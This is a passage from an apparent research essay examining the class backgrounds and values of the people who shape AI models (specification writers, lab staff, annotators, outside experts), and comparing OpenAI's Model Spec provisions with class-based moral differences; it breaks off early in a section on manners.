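The potential effect of new recruits on a team's outlook depends on who is already in it. Four groups influence a model's values: the people who write the specification, the researchers and engineers who train the model, the annotators who rank its answers, and the outside experts who advise on it or test it. These groups hold very different positions in society. The best public evidence concerns annotators who worked on two models in 2022, and much less is known about everyone else.

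### Authors of specifications

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba to find out who chose the models' values. For half of the families, the documentation does not identify who did. Chalkidis concludes that the development team most likely chose the values on its employer's behalf. Some early teams were uneasy about this. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that people like them should not settle such questions alone. Later documentation mostly omits the subject.

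All six families have roughly the same three goals, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the industry borrowed from a framework that Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2021. Askell and colleagues chose these goals partly because they were "simple and memorable". Askell had earlier worked on InstructGPT, an early training method at OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic. Anthropic also credits Askell as the primary author of the constitution that it published in January 2026 as its specification for the Claude models.

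Askell has a doctorate in philosophy, as does Joe Carlsmith, who wrote parts of the constitution. Chris Olah, another contributor, has no university degree. Three people are too few to generalize from, but the two philosophers show that the rules aren't written only by engineers. In van de Werfhorst's European data, professors were well to the left of engineers, so it could matter which of these backgrounds the writers come from.

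In its account of the process, OpenAI names the departments that contribute to its specification but gives no figures on the contributors' education or background. Those departments mainly employ people in jobs that normally require a degree, so nearly all the contributors probably belong to the professional class by occupation.

### Researchers and engineers

Most figures on where AI researchers studied come from online profiles, not from their employers. Briefly's *New ranking* reports a count of OpenAI staff in which Stanford led by a wide margin, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) describes another count, in which the top ten universities were all American. Both rank universities by how many employees attended them, so neither gives the share of staff with a degree.

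The share of AI developers with a university degree is probably very high, though the direct evidence is thin. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is an interview study of 23 AI startup entrepreneurs. All but one had at least a bachelor's degree, and about two thirds had a master's, a doctorate or a medical degree. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) counts the AI-related degrees that American universities award, but not the degrees of people who work at AI labs. It mentions that OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school.

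*What share of Europe's AI engineers hold an elite-university degree?* (Sangarde-Brown, 2026), a company blog post, reports that 25% of them do. SignalFire's *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools*, an investor's undated blog post, claims that the share of AI hires with doctorates or from top schools has fallen considerably since peaking in 2015. Neither company is a disinterested source. Both posts also cover the whole industry, and the few labs that write the most widely used specifications may recruit differently.

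None of these counts records what the employees' parents did for a living, which is a serious gap because graduates from working-class homes may keep some of the moral views they grew up with. The list of universities gives some indication of family background. *Mobility Report Cards* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2017) found that twelve elite American colleges, including Stanford and MIT, had more students from the richest 1% of families than from the poorest half. But that finding concerns undergraduates, and Berkeley, a public university, was not among the twelve. Many researchers also grew up in another country's class system, since CEA reports that people without American citizenship earn more than half of the AI-related doctorates awarded in the United States.

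Pay sets lab employees apart from most other professionals. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). This average is about 29 times the median annual pay of an American worker, though a few very large awards may pull it far above what a typical employee receives. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that some of OpenAI's top researchers can earn more than $10 million a year. Salary alone can be badly misleading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a salary of $76,000 and no equity in the company, so a survey that asks only about salary might group him with electricians.

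These employees have a similar education to the graduates in the value surveys. In those surveys, education was associated with cultural liberalism, and high income with less support for redistribution. This is weak evidence that AI researchers combine the two, because very few respondents had comparable income or wealth, and someone who became a millionaire at 28 may not think like someone who inherited a fortune or built up a business over 30 years.

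The mix of occupations is also changing. Epoch AI, a research organization, analysed the labs' job advertisements and found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Many of these are technical jobs helping business customers use the models. Job openings don't show the makeup of a company's current staff, and sales staff may have little to do with the specification. Still, they hear customers' complaints, and a business customer may be more annoyed by a chatbot that lectures its users than by one that is too permissive.

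### Annotators with degrees and little power

Of the 40 or so contractors who worked on InstructGPT, 19 answered a voluntary, anonymous survey by Ouyang and colleagues. Ten of them (52.6%) had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, seven (36.8%) had a master's, and two (10.5%) had only a high school degree. None had a doctorate. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%, and about three quarters of the respondents were under 35.

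We know nothing about the education of the other half of the team. Even if none of them had a degree, graduates would have made up more than 40% of the annotators, and a large majority is much more likely.

These annotators were professionals by education but not by occupation. The researchers decided what counted as a good answer, wrote the instructions and ruled on difficult cases in a shared chat room. The annotators applied these rules when choosing between answers. They were contractors whom OpenAI found through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Researchers at the leading labs have much more bargaining power. Labs compete so hard for them that Fortune (2026) compares the market to a professional sports draft. A researcher who dislikes a rule can argue with its author or take an offer from a rival lab, while a contractor who keeps disagreeing with the rule appears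 to be doing the job badly.

Their pay is harder to judge because the same survey did not include a question about how much they earned. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that OpenAI had paid them fairly, but an hourly rate that an American graduate would turn down might be good pay in Dhaka.

Class is also relative to the country a person lives in. Degrees are rarer in Bangladesh than in the United States, so a Bangladeshi graduate may have a higher social standing at home than an American graduate does. The fact that both went to university does not mean they share a moral outlook. Most of the evidence linking education to moral views comes from Europe and the Americas, and even there the size of the class gap in moral views varies between countries.

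Anthropic recruited differently for a similar project in 2022. According to Chalkidis, its annotators all lived in the United States, about two thirds were white, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Well under half of American adults have a bachelor's degree, so this group too was unusually well educated. Many came from Mechanical Turk, where they held the "Master" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a good record and is unrelated to a master's degree.

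### Screening for agreement

OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Candidates flagged "sensitive" text, meaning anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, including sexual, violent, judgemental and political passages. They also ranked model answers from best to worst. The researchers did both tasks themselves and compared their answers with the candidates'. They then scored the replies candidates wrote to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge.

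The researchers made the final choice subjectively, but they used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Ouyang and colleagues mention that researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarization project agreed with one another only 73% of the time. The tasks were different, but candidates may have had to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers would have agreed among themselves.

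A test like this can favor people who share the researchers' judgments, wherever they come from. Suppose that half of the candidates share the researchers' moral outlook and agree with them on 80% of test items, while the other half do not and agree on 70%. On a test of 100 items with a firm cutoff of 75, about 91% of the like-minded candidates would pass, compared with 16% of the others. The like-minded half of the applicants would then make up about 85% of those who passed. The team could still include people from a dozen countries and seem diverse to an observer who looked only at nationality.

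These figures are only an illustration, and the evidence from InstructGPT suggests a weaker effect. OpenAI also hired annotators from the same two suppliers without screening them. These annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened team did. They also agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team, so the screening doesn't seem to have made the team's judgments unusually uniform.

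But this comparison hardly tested moral disagreement. Most prompts asked for things like stories, ideas and factual answers. Only 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, which is about 365 prompts, or nine for each contractor. Two people can easily agree that one poem is better than another and still disagree about whether the family that ate its dog did something wrong. For most prompts, only one contractor ranked the answers, so if somebody had submitted the dog story, the reward model might have been trained on a single person's reaction to it.

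The prompts also came from a narrow group. Most of those used to train the reward model were from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the customer base towards the company's own networks.

Anthropic, by contrast, did not filter its 2022 annotators by agreement, and it let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the variety. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that disagreement was higher, with an agreement rate of 63%. The same paper reports that Menick et al. went further than OpenAI by relying on a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts.

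Screening annotators for agreement makes sense when a question has a right answer, since an annotator who often disagrees with experts about facts is probably making mistakes. It is harder to defend for moral questions. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a model can learn balanced answers from people who each hold a firm and different view, so no individual annotator has to be balanced. If they are right, screening for agreement removes disagreement that could have helped the model. Experiments could test whether annotators' backgrounds change their ratings enough for this to matter.

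### Crowdworkers, consultants and doctors

Today's annotators may differ greatly from those of 2022, but the companies publish too little for anyone to check. Chalkidis found no demographic information on annotators in OpenAI's documentation from GPT-4 onwards. Google and Alibaba do not explain in their documentation for Gemma and Qwen how they chose annotators, and Meta described its tests for annotators of Llama 2 but not who passed them. Anthropic stated for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that it uses several "data work platforms", whose workers choose between answers, but it did not describe those workers.

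*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, summarizes studies in which crowdworkers were younger and more educated than the general population but had lower incomes. Many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage, and they have no health insurance or job security. Gordon works for Prolific, a crowdwork platform, so the course is unlikely to be biased against the industry.

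Journalists have found worse conditions in poorer countries. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in 2023 that Kenyan workers for the outsourcing company Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. They were helping to build a filter for toxic text rather than ranking a chatbot's answers, but they too had to apply someone else's definition of what is unacceptable. The Washington Post reported the same year that many Filipinos working for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, earned far below the local minimum wage.

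Other annotators in these regions are much better off. *GENDIS* (2026), a research project on how YouTube commenters discuss gender, used three annotators each from India, Kenya and Nigeria. All three Kenyans had degrees, in fields such as engineering and law, and the project paid its annotators consultants' rates. A "Kenyan annotator" may be a lawyer doing short-term consultancy or someone earning less than $2 an hour, so nationality alone is weak evidence of class.

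Some suppliers now seek out graduates. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, drew 56% of its annotators from India and 24% from Nigeria. The supplier generally wanted people with at least a bachelor's degree for both its "technical" and "non-technical" pools. Even in the non-technical pool, 40% had an engineering degree. These annotators worked on computer tasks, not moral questions, but if a supplier uses the same people for both, engineers may have more say in moral questions than anyone intended.

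The companies also hire specialists, because models have become good enough that an ordinary annotator often can't tell whether an answer about medicine or law is right. Eckman and colleagues list doctors, lawyers and linguists as expert annotators, whom they describe as expensive, scarce and used for specialized tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits such people for AI developers, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That is over 40 times the top rate Perrigo reported for Sama's workers in Kenya. Scale and Surge, better known for supplying crowdworkers, also recruit people with doctorates.

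A doctor paid $85 an hour belongs to the professional class by education, occupation and income, so the move to experts probably brings annotators closer to the developers in class. It doesn't necessarily bring in all of that class's moral views. A cardiologist who checks whether a model gives the right dose of a drug expresses no opinion on authority or purity. But medical advice also involves values, such as how bluntly to tell a patient bad news or how far to respect a refusal of treatment, and here the cardiologist will probably apply what doctors learn in training. A supplier that recruits mostly lawyers might also pass on different priorities from one that recruits mostly doctors, since practising doctors were unusually altruistic in the money games, while elite law students cared more than others about the total payoff.

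Companies consult other experts before releasing a model. OpenAI asked more than 50 people to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4. It acknowledged in its documentation (2023) that these experts tended to have doctorates, other advanced education or experience in industry, and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It added that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". Google has an internal council that reviews its models and draws on outside expertise, but Chalkidis found no sign that the council or its advisers choose the models' values.

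### Model-written feedback

The number of human ratings that companies collected grew quickly at first. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and a year later Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. In 2024, Meta reported that most of its training data for Llama 3 was "model-generated", and Chalkidis concludes that the same is true of Alibaba's recent models. No company in Chalkidis's survey gives the share of ratings that now comes from models.

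People can still judge what a model has written, so the use of model-written text in training does not show that models have replaced most human raters. Meta had people compare and edit answers for Llama 3. Chalkidis could not tell whether or how the companies behind the newest models he examined, Claude 4 and GPT-5, use human ratings in training.

A model can also propose a label for a person to confirm or correct, which is faster and cheaper than labeling from scratch. But Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had extracted from a table, and warn that such suggestions can lead people to accept the AI's mistakes. A company could truthfully report that a person had approved every label even if the model had decided most of them.

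Eckman and colleagues report that models match human annotators well on narrow, structured tasks but can fail on subjective or ambiguous ones. This suggests that developers have the most reason to keep paying people for questions like the one about the dog, where annotators' class is also most likely to affect the answer. But such questions made up only about 1% of InstructGPT's prompts, and a company that wants to save money may not treat them separately.

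## Surveys comparing AI practitioners' values with the public's

Degrees and salaries are only indirect evidence of what AI developers care about. A few researchers have asked developers directly, sometimes with the same questions they asked the public. Most of these surveys cover people who work in AI or technology in general, and hardly any identify the few who write specifications.

### Twelve values for AI systems

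*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of Americans. A survey company recruited 743 people to match the census on gender, age, race, region and household income, but not education. Another 755 were crowdworkers, many of whom had probably labelled data for AI models. The remaining 175 were AI practitioners, people whose work relates to AI or machine learning; 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came through mailing lists at one large technology company.

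The researchers dropped anyone who failed more than one attention check, which left groups of 516, 607 and 140 people. The representative sample lost almost a third of its members, while each of the other two groups lost a fifth, so it is probably less representative than intended.

Participants first picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of twelve. They then rated how much some of these values mattered for particular systems, such as one that predicts whether a patient has a disease or one that recommends films. Finally, they chose between two conflicting values, for example by deciding whether developers should collect more sensitive data to make a system's predictions more accurate.

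The public most often picked safety, with 76% putting it in their top five. More than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely. They were more likely than the public to pick fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity, and less likely to pick safety and performance.

Practitioners also rated most values lower than the public did. After adjustment for politics, gender, race and other characteristics, the gap was about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations for privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency. They rated autonomy, meaning that a system leaves people with choices and control over their lives, about as highly as everyone else did.

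Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did but rated it lower. These results are compatible because someone who rates everything lower can still rank fairness near the top. Adjusting for politics also removes some of practitioners' extra concern for fairness from the comparison, because liberals cared more about it and were common among practitioners.

The groups mostly agreed when values conflicted. All three put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance. They disagreed most about whether to prioritise fairness or performance. The public split almost evenly and practitioners leaned towards fairness, but the difference was not significant after adjustment.

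Crowdworkers' priorities were close to the public's, although they picked accountability less often and rated several values slightly lower. The paper's text and its regression table are inconsistent on whether crowdworkers leaned toward fairness or performance. American crowdworkers who rank a model's answers may bring views closer to the public's than the developers would. This is much less certain for annotators in other countries, or for a team that a developer has screened for agreement with its own researchers.

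### Education, politics and the remaining gap

Education did not significantly predict any of the importance ratings or choices between values. This counts against explaining the practitioners' views by class, at least if class is measured by education. But the analysis also adjusted for politics, so if education affected these answers by making people more liberal, the effect would appear under politics instead. The analysis did not include income.

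Politics explains part of the gap. Among practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference between the two groups' views of fairness. Women and Black respondents tended to give higher ratings, and their underrepresentation among practitioners accounts for about 15% of the difference between practitioners' ratings and the public's. Women made up 40% of practitioners and 52% of the public, while Black respondents made up 2.2% of practitioners and 15% of the public.

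Most of both differences is therefore unexplained. Technical knowledge does not obviously explain practitioners' lower ratings, because people familiar with machine learning gave much the same ratings as others. Recruitment may have made the gap in ratings look smaller than it is, because practitioners who volunteer for a survey on AI ethics are likely to care more about these values than their colleagues do.

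The list of values is a bigger problem for studying class differences. Jakesch and colleagues took most of it from published AI ethics guidelines, and it has no entry for authority, tradition or purity. The closest value to loyalty is solidarity. A respondent who wanted a chatbot to uphold respect for parents or for the flag could not say so. The list mostly omits the moral concerns that most clearly separated low-SES adults from students in the 1993 interviews, so a survey built on it could easily miss a class difference.

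The systems in the survey also predicted loan repayments or chose advertisements rather than holding conversations. People may want different things from a chatbot that gives them advice.

### How people who build agents justify their choices

Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, looked at the reasons behind such choices. They interviewed 11 people who build, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Each interview took about 30 minutes and covered three business scenarios that became harder in stages.

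In one scenario, an agent assigns jobs to field workers. It gives more work to people who accept overtime and irregular hours, and so favours men, younger workers and people without children. Customers then use the agent's recommendations to help decide bonuses, promotions and performance ratings that can lead to dismissal. The interviewees had to say whether the company selling the agent should do anything about this.

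Most of them rarely mentioned the twelve values. Roberts and Zarrin sorted their answers into three kinds of reasoning:

- Customer-centred reasoning appealed to the law, business interests and the customer's right to decide. One software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
- Design-centred reasoning looked for technical safeguards, such as having a person make the final decision.
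- Ethics-centred reasoning held the seller to more than the law or company policy required. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said one product manager.

The customer in these scenarios is the business that buys the agent. An interviewee who defers to the customer is therefore letting an employer decide how to treat its field workers, whatever the interviewee thinks of the result. A rule based on this deference would reflect customers' priorities more than its author's own morals. It could still favour one class over another, because employers, not field workers, buy these systems.

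Most interviewees relied mainly on one kind of reasoning. Technical staff tended to reason about design, while product and project staff were split between reasoning about customers and about ethics. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just 11 interviewees. The classification was also subjective, and the paper quotes an engineering manager as an example of design-centred reasoning but later calls the same person consistently customer-focused.

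### Optimism about AI

Experts and the public differ most about AI itself. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts in late 2024. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
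| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Very or extremely concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Very or extremely concerned about less human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Very or extremely concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
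| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

Many of these differences could come from different predictions rather than different values. Experts may worry less about job losses mainly because fewer of them expect any. However, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, while the public was more likely to expect losses among teachers and doctors.

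The experts were mostly men and mostly young, but this can't explain much of their optimism. In the general public, only 22% of men and 21% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 56% of the experts. Education might matter more, since 86% of the experts had postgraduate training. A comparison with lawyers or doctors would help to show whether highly educated people in general share this optimism.

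The experts also disagreed with one another. Among men, 63% expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of women. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Two thirds of the experts worked at universities and only a fifth at companies, so the overall figures probably understate how much people in the industry trust these companies. Only about 12% of the experts McClain and colleagues tried to survey took part.

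McClain and colleagues also asked whose views AI designers take into account. Three quarters of experts thought designers took men's views into account at least somewhat well, and 44% thought so for women's views. The figures were 73% for white adults' views and 27% for Black adults' views. The published comparisons cover gender, race and ethnicity, so they don't show whether experts think designers neglect people without degrees.

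Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that about half of 5,023 adults surveyed in June 2025 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships. Staff at an AI company who expect AI to help people might not consider how a chatbot could weaken friendships, even if they value friendship as much as anyone.

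### Technology founders

Founders have far more power over a company's direction than most of its employees do. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed 691 technology founders and chief executives, and analysed the responses of the 603 who were American citizens or residents. Most were millionaires. The researchers compared them with 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public, all surveyed in February 2017.

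The founders were culturally liberal, with 96% supporting same-sex marriage and 79% viewing abortion as a matter of personal choice. They scored very low on authoritarianism, which the researchers measured by asking whether children should be obedient or self-reliant, and well-mannered or curious. Self-reliance and curiosity, the less authoritarian answers, are close to the qualities that Kohn expected parents in professional jobs to value.

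Their economic views depart from the usual pattern, in which richer people support redistribution less. Among them, 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 76% wanted higher taxes on people earning more than $250,000. Yet 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers. And 74% wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the public and 18% of Democratic donors.

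The researchers also asked everyone to choose among four policy combinations. Here, "redistribute" means taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes, and "regulate" means regulating business tightly.

| Preferred combination | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Redistribute only | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
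| Regulate only | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

The survey included only about 70 millionaires, but the founders also differed from college-educated Democrats. The differences remained after adjusting for education, gender, age and income. Founders seem willing to pay taxes that help poorer people, but much less willing to give workers power over their employers. This does not fit well with the idea that the professional class shares a single outlook, unless the founders hold an unusual version of it.

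In one experiment, Broockman and colleagues asked half of the founders and half of the public whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and 93% of founders said it was. The other half of each group were asked about florists who raise their prices on a holiday. Founders had no obvious stake in flowers, but 96% called this fair too, while 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans in the public called it unfair. A user could easily ask a chatbot a similar question. A reply that treats the higher price as ordinary supply and demand would suit nearly every founder and contradict most of the public in both parties.

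Founders may have held such views before they became founders. In a separate survey at Stanford, computer science students already shared many of the founders' views, while biology students did not. The field may attract people who already hold these views, much as the economics students valued power from their first weeks at university.

The survey covers technology founders in general and is almost a decade old. The heads of today's AI companies may think differently, and founders' politics may have changed since 2017.

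### Technology employees

Technology employees seem to be further left than the people who run their companies. In *Unique values among workers in tech*, an Institute for Futures Studies interview, the political scientist Niels Selling describes a study of American technology workers that he did with Pontus Strimling. Only employees in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and no sector's employees were more anti-establishment, an attitude that includes distrust of mainstream media, established politicians and the two-party system. Technology leaders were less conservative than leaders in other sectors, but the gap between them and their employees was still the fourth largest among 18 sectors.

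Selling attributes the pattern to the profession rather than the firms, because technology workers held these views whatever kind of company they worked for. He thinks companies have to pay attention to such views because highly skilled employees have more influence over their employers. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Why AI is so alert to racism*, he gives ChatGPT's alertness to racism and sexism as an example of this influence.

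A company has reasons to avoid racist answers besides its employees' values, including the law, bad publicity and its customers' preferences, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems. To show that employees' values made the difference, researchers would have to compare companies whose staff hold different views, or trace how a particular rule came about.

*The high-tech elite* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) used Schwartz's basic values and European Social Survey data from 2012 to 2020. Technology workers put more weight on openness to change and universalism and less on conservatism. Developers differed from both other occupations and their own colleagues, whereas technology workers who were not developers resembled professionals and managers outside technology. As AI labs hire more sales staff, their employees' average values might therefore move closer to those of other professionals.

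Van de Werfhorst found that engineers were among the most conservative professionals in the same European survey, which seems to contradict this. Software developers may differ from civil or mechanical engineers. The measures also differ, and a person can value novelty and independence while holding fairly conservative views on taxes or immigration.

It is also unclear how much of the developers' outlook comes from their work. BFHU's press release on the study, *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future* (2025), suggests that it may reflect the fact that they are mostly young, well-educated and affluent men. Youth and education could well make a group less attached to tradition, but being male would not usually make it more liberal.

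### AI safety researchers

Safety researchers are a much smaller group, and some of them work at the companies that write specifications. In 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Respondents included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 55% called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one.

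The AE Studio survey is unusual in measuring moral foundations directly, using a three-scale version of the moral foundations questionnaire. Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism, which covers respect for authority, loyalty and social norms, and high on compassion. Their scores on liberty, the wish to be free from government control, were spread around the middle, leaning slightly towards liberty. Still, more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which most founders who dislike regulation would presumably find hard to accept.

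AE Studio compared the safety researchers' moral scores with those of about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion and lower on liberty than the safety researchers. A comparison with the public, or especially with other graduates, would have been more useful here. Education is only weakly related to authority and loyalty, so the safety researchers' low scores on traditionalism may reflect who joins this field more than the values of the professional class.

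These results may also reflect who filled in the survey. AE Studio recruited almost all respondents through two online forums and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. One respondent, Williams, commented that the survey had circulated among members of AI Safety Camp, a training programme then short of money, and that the donation was a strong reason to take part. Williams was unsure of having enough experience to count as an alignment researcher. Thirty-seven respondents chose the programme as their charity, more than chose any other. Williams also noticed that answers to the political questions varied a little depending on which respondents were included.

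## What published specifications ask of models, read against class differences

AI developers' own opinions are an unreliable guide to their specifications, because a company may publish rules that few of its staff would choose for themselves. OpenAI has forbidden erotica and demanded obedience from its models, and a team could write both rules even if its members were culturally liberal and prized their own independence.

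### Two OpenAI documents

The main document compared here is the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised the document in December 2025, mainly to add principles for teenagers, and again in August 2026, when it also clarified how models should handle false premises and describe their own limits. The August changes may affect the provision on uncertainty, but the notes mention no substantial change to the other provisions compared here.

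The second, older document contains the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues gave to InstructGPT's annotators. Both documents come from the same company, so the results may not hold for other specifications, such as Anthropic's constitution.

OpenAI gives most provisions in the Model Spec a level of authority, which determines who can override them. Nobody can override a "root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Developers, the businesses that build services on the model, can override "developer" rules. Users can override "user" rules by asking explicitly. Context can override "guidelines", so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly agreed to some swearing.

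The comparison starts with a moral difference between classes and a prediction of what professional-class authors would write if they followed their own class's outlook. It then sets the actual rule beside that prediction, along with another reason a company might want the same rule. This is only a rough test, because matches are easy to find in a text one already knows. A stricter test would have people from several classes independently rate every provision without knowing the hypothesis.

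| Provision and level | Prediction from class differences | What OpenAI requires | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several viewpoints (user) | Students were less willing than low-SES adults to call harmless offences wrong everywhere: take no side | On most moral questions, describe laws, norms and cultural views "without taking a stance" | Customers hold every kind of opinion |
| Objectivity (user) | No direct evidence on class; professional training suggests trust in research | Emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support | Wrong answers drive customers away |
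| Uncertainty (guideline) | Educated people are less authoritarian, so perhaps more at ease with doubt: admit it | Admit doubt that should affect what the user does, but avoid excessive hedging | Models make mistakes and rarely know the user's full situation |
| User autonomy (general principle) | Students and people with self-directed work value autonomy more: leave choices to the individual | Help users reach their own decisions | Customers like control, and may blame the company for bad advice |
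| Fairness (root) | Education makes almost no difference: no clear prediction | Apply the same standards whatever a person's demographic traits | Discrimination law |
| Erotica and gore (system) | Educated people put slightly less weight on purity: allow them for adults | Forbid them except in contexts such as science, history, news and art | Law, protection of minors, reputation |
| Tone of refusals (guideline) | American professionals admired people who avoid conflict: decline smoothly | Decline without preaching | Customers dislike lectures |
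| Referral to professionals (developer) | Respect for authority could point either way: no clear prediction | Inform, but leave definitive medical, legal and financial advice to licensed professionals | Licensing law and liability |

The provisions on viewpoints, autonomy and refusals fit the predictions fairly well, but the one on erotica and gore contradicts them. The other four barely test the idea, because research on class gives too little reason to expect one rule rather than another.

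### Which moral questions have two sides

A model that followed the rule on viewpoints would probably respond to the story of the family that ate its dog by describing different customs and letting the user judge. This is close to the "customs differ" reply, which is not quite neutral.

OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, which it says models should clearly call wrong. These are wrongs under what Shweder calls the ethics of autonomy. OpenAI gives no example of an act that models should condemn only because it is disrespectful or degrading. The students in the 1993 interviews made a similar distinction when they condemned pushing a boy off a swing far more readily than eating a dog. But people of every class condemn genocide, so the exception alone is weak evidence of a professional outlook.

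In a sample exchange from OpenAI's specification, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading hardcore erotica with their wife. The approved reply is that it is "perfectly okay" as long as both are comfortable with it. OpenAI rejects as judgmental a reply that invites the user to consider whether the habit fits their values. Many religious people would see a moral question here, but the approved reply does not mention their view. By contrast, OpenAI tells models to take no side on euthanasia.

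Neither law nor safety obviously requires that euthanasia get a second viewpoint and a couple's erotica not, so the writers' own outlook could easily influence the decision. The approved reply judges the couple's habit by consent and comfort, as the Philadelphia students might have done. A business might also want its product to give this reply to a customer who is looking for reassurance.

Other sample answers go against moral views that are more common among educated people. When a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply is "Absolutely!", followed by warm words about history and sacrifice. OpenAI rejects as heavy-handed a reply that treats the holiday as an occasion for critical reflection and activism. Educated people put slightly less weight on loyalty, so authors who followed the views of their class would have been more likely to approve the critical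 reply.

OpenAI shows similar respect for authority and tradition elsewhere, and the following examples don't resemble the stereotype of a professional who lectures everyone else. It approves a respectful description of the jirga, a traditional council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and rejects a reply saying that modern courts should replace it. A teenager grounded for coming home late should get sympathy, but not a suggestion to sneak out of the window. Someone who wants to start a tobacco company should get a business plan without a discussion of ethics.

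OpenAI's assumptions about what users want in life are easier to connect with class. OpenAI tells models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for "self-actualization", kindness, truth and human flourishing. Another provision lists learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking as users' default long-term goals. These preferences and goals are closest to self-direction and universalism in Schwartz's circle of values. Neither provision mentions providing for a family, keeping a faith or living securely, although the working-class men Lamont studied judged people partly by whether they provided for their families.

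The omission matters less when the model knows something about the user. In one sample, a user who is tired of being passed over for promotion wants help with a resignation letter. The approved reply first reminds the user of their earlier wish to save for a home and keep a stable income. Models should also assume by default that users want what an average, reasonable person wants, which could include all the missing goals.

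People can also change many of these defaults. If a frustrated user says they don't want to hear both sides, the model should argue from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. A business can have the model oppose affirmative action, so a church could presumably build a chatbot that condemns the family's dinner. The defaults therefore matter most for people who never change them. People with less schooling may change them less often, but this is only a guess.

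### Manners, credentials and equal treatment

The Model Spec's most openly professional guidance is about manners. By default, a model should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and users should be able to show its replies to a coworker, teacher or doctor. It should answer "Hello" politely, and may say "Yo!" only if the user has set a casual tone.

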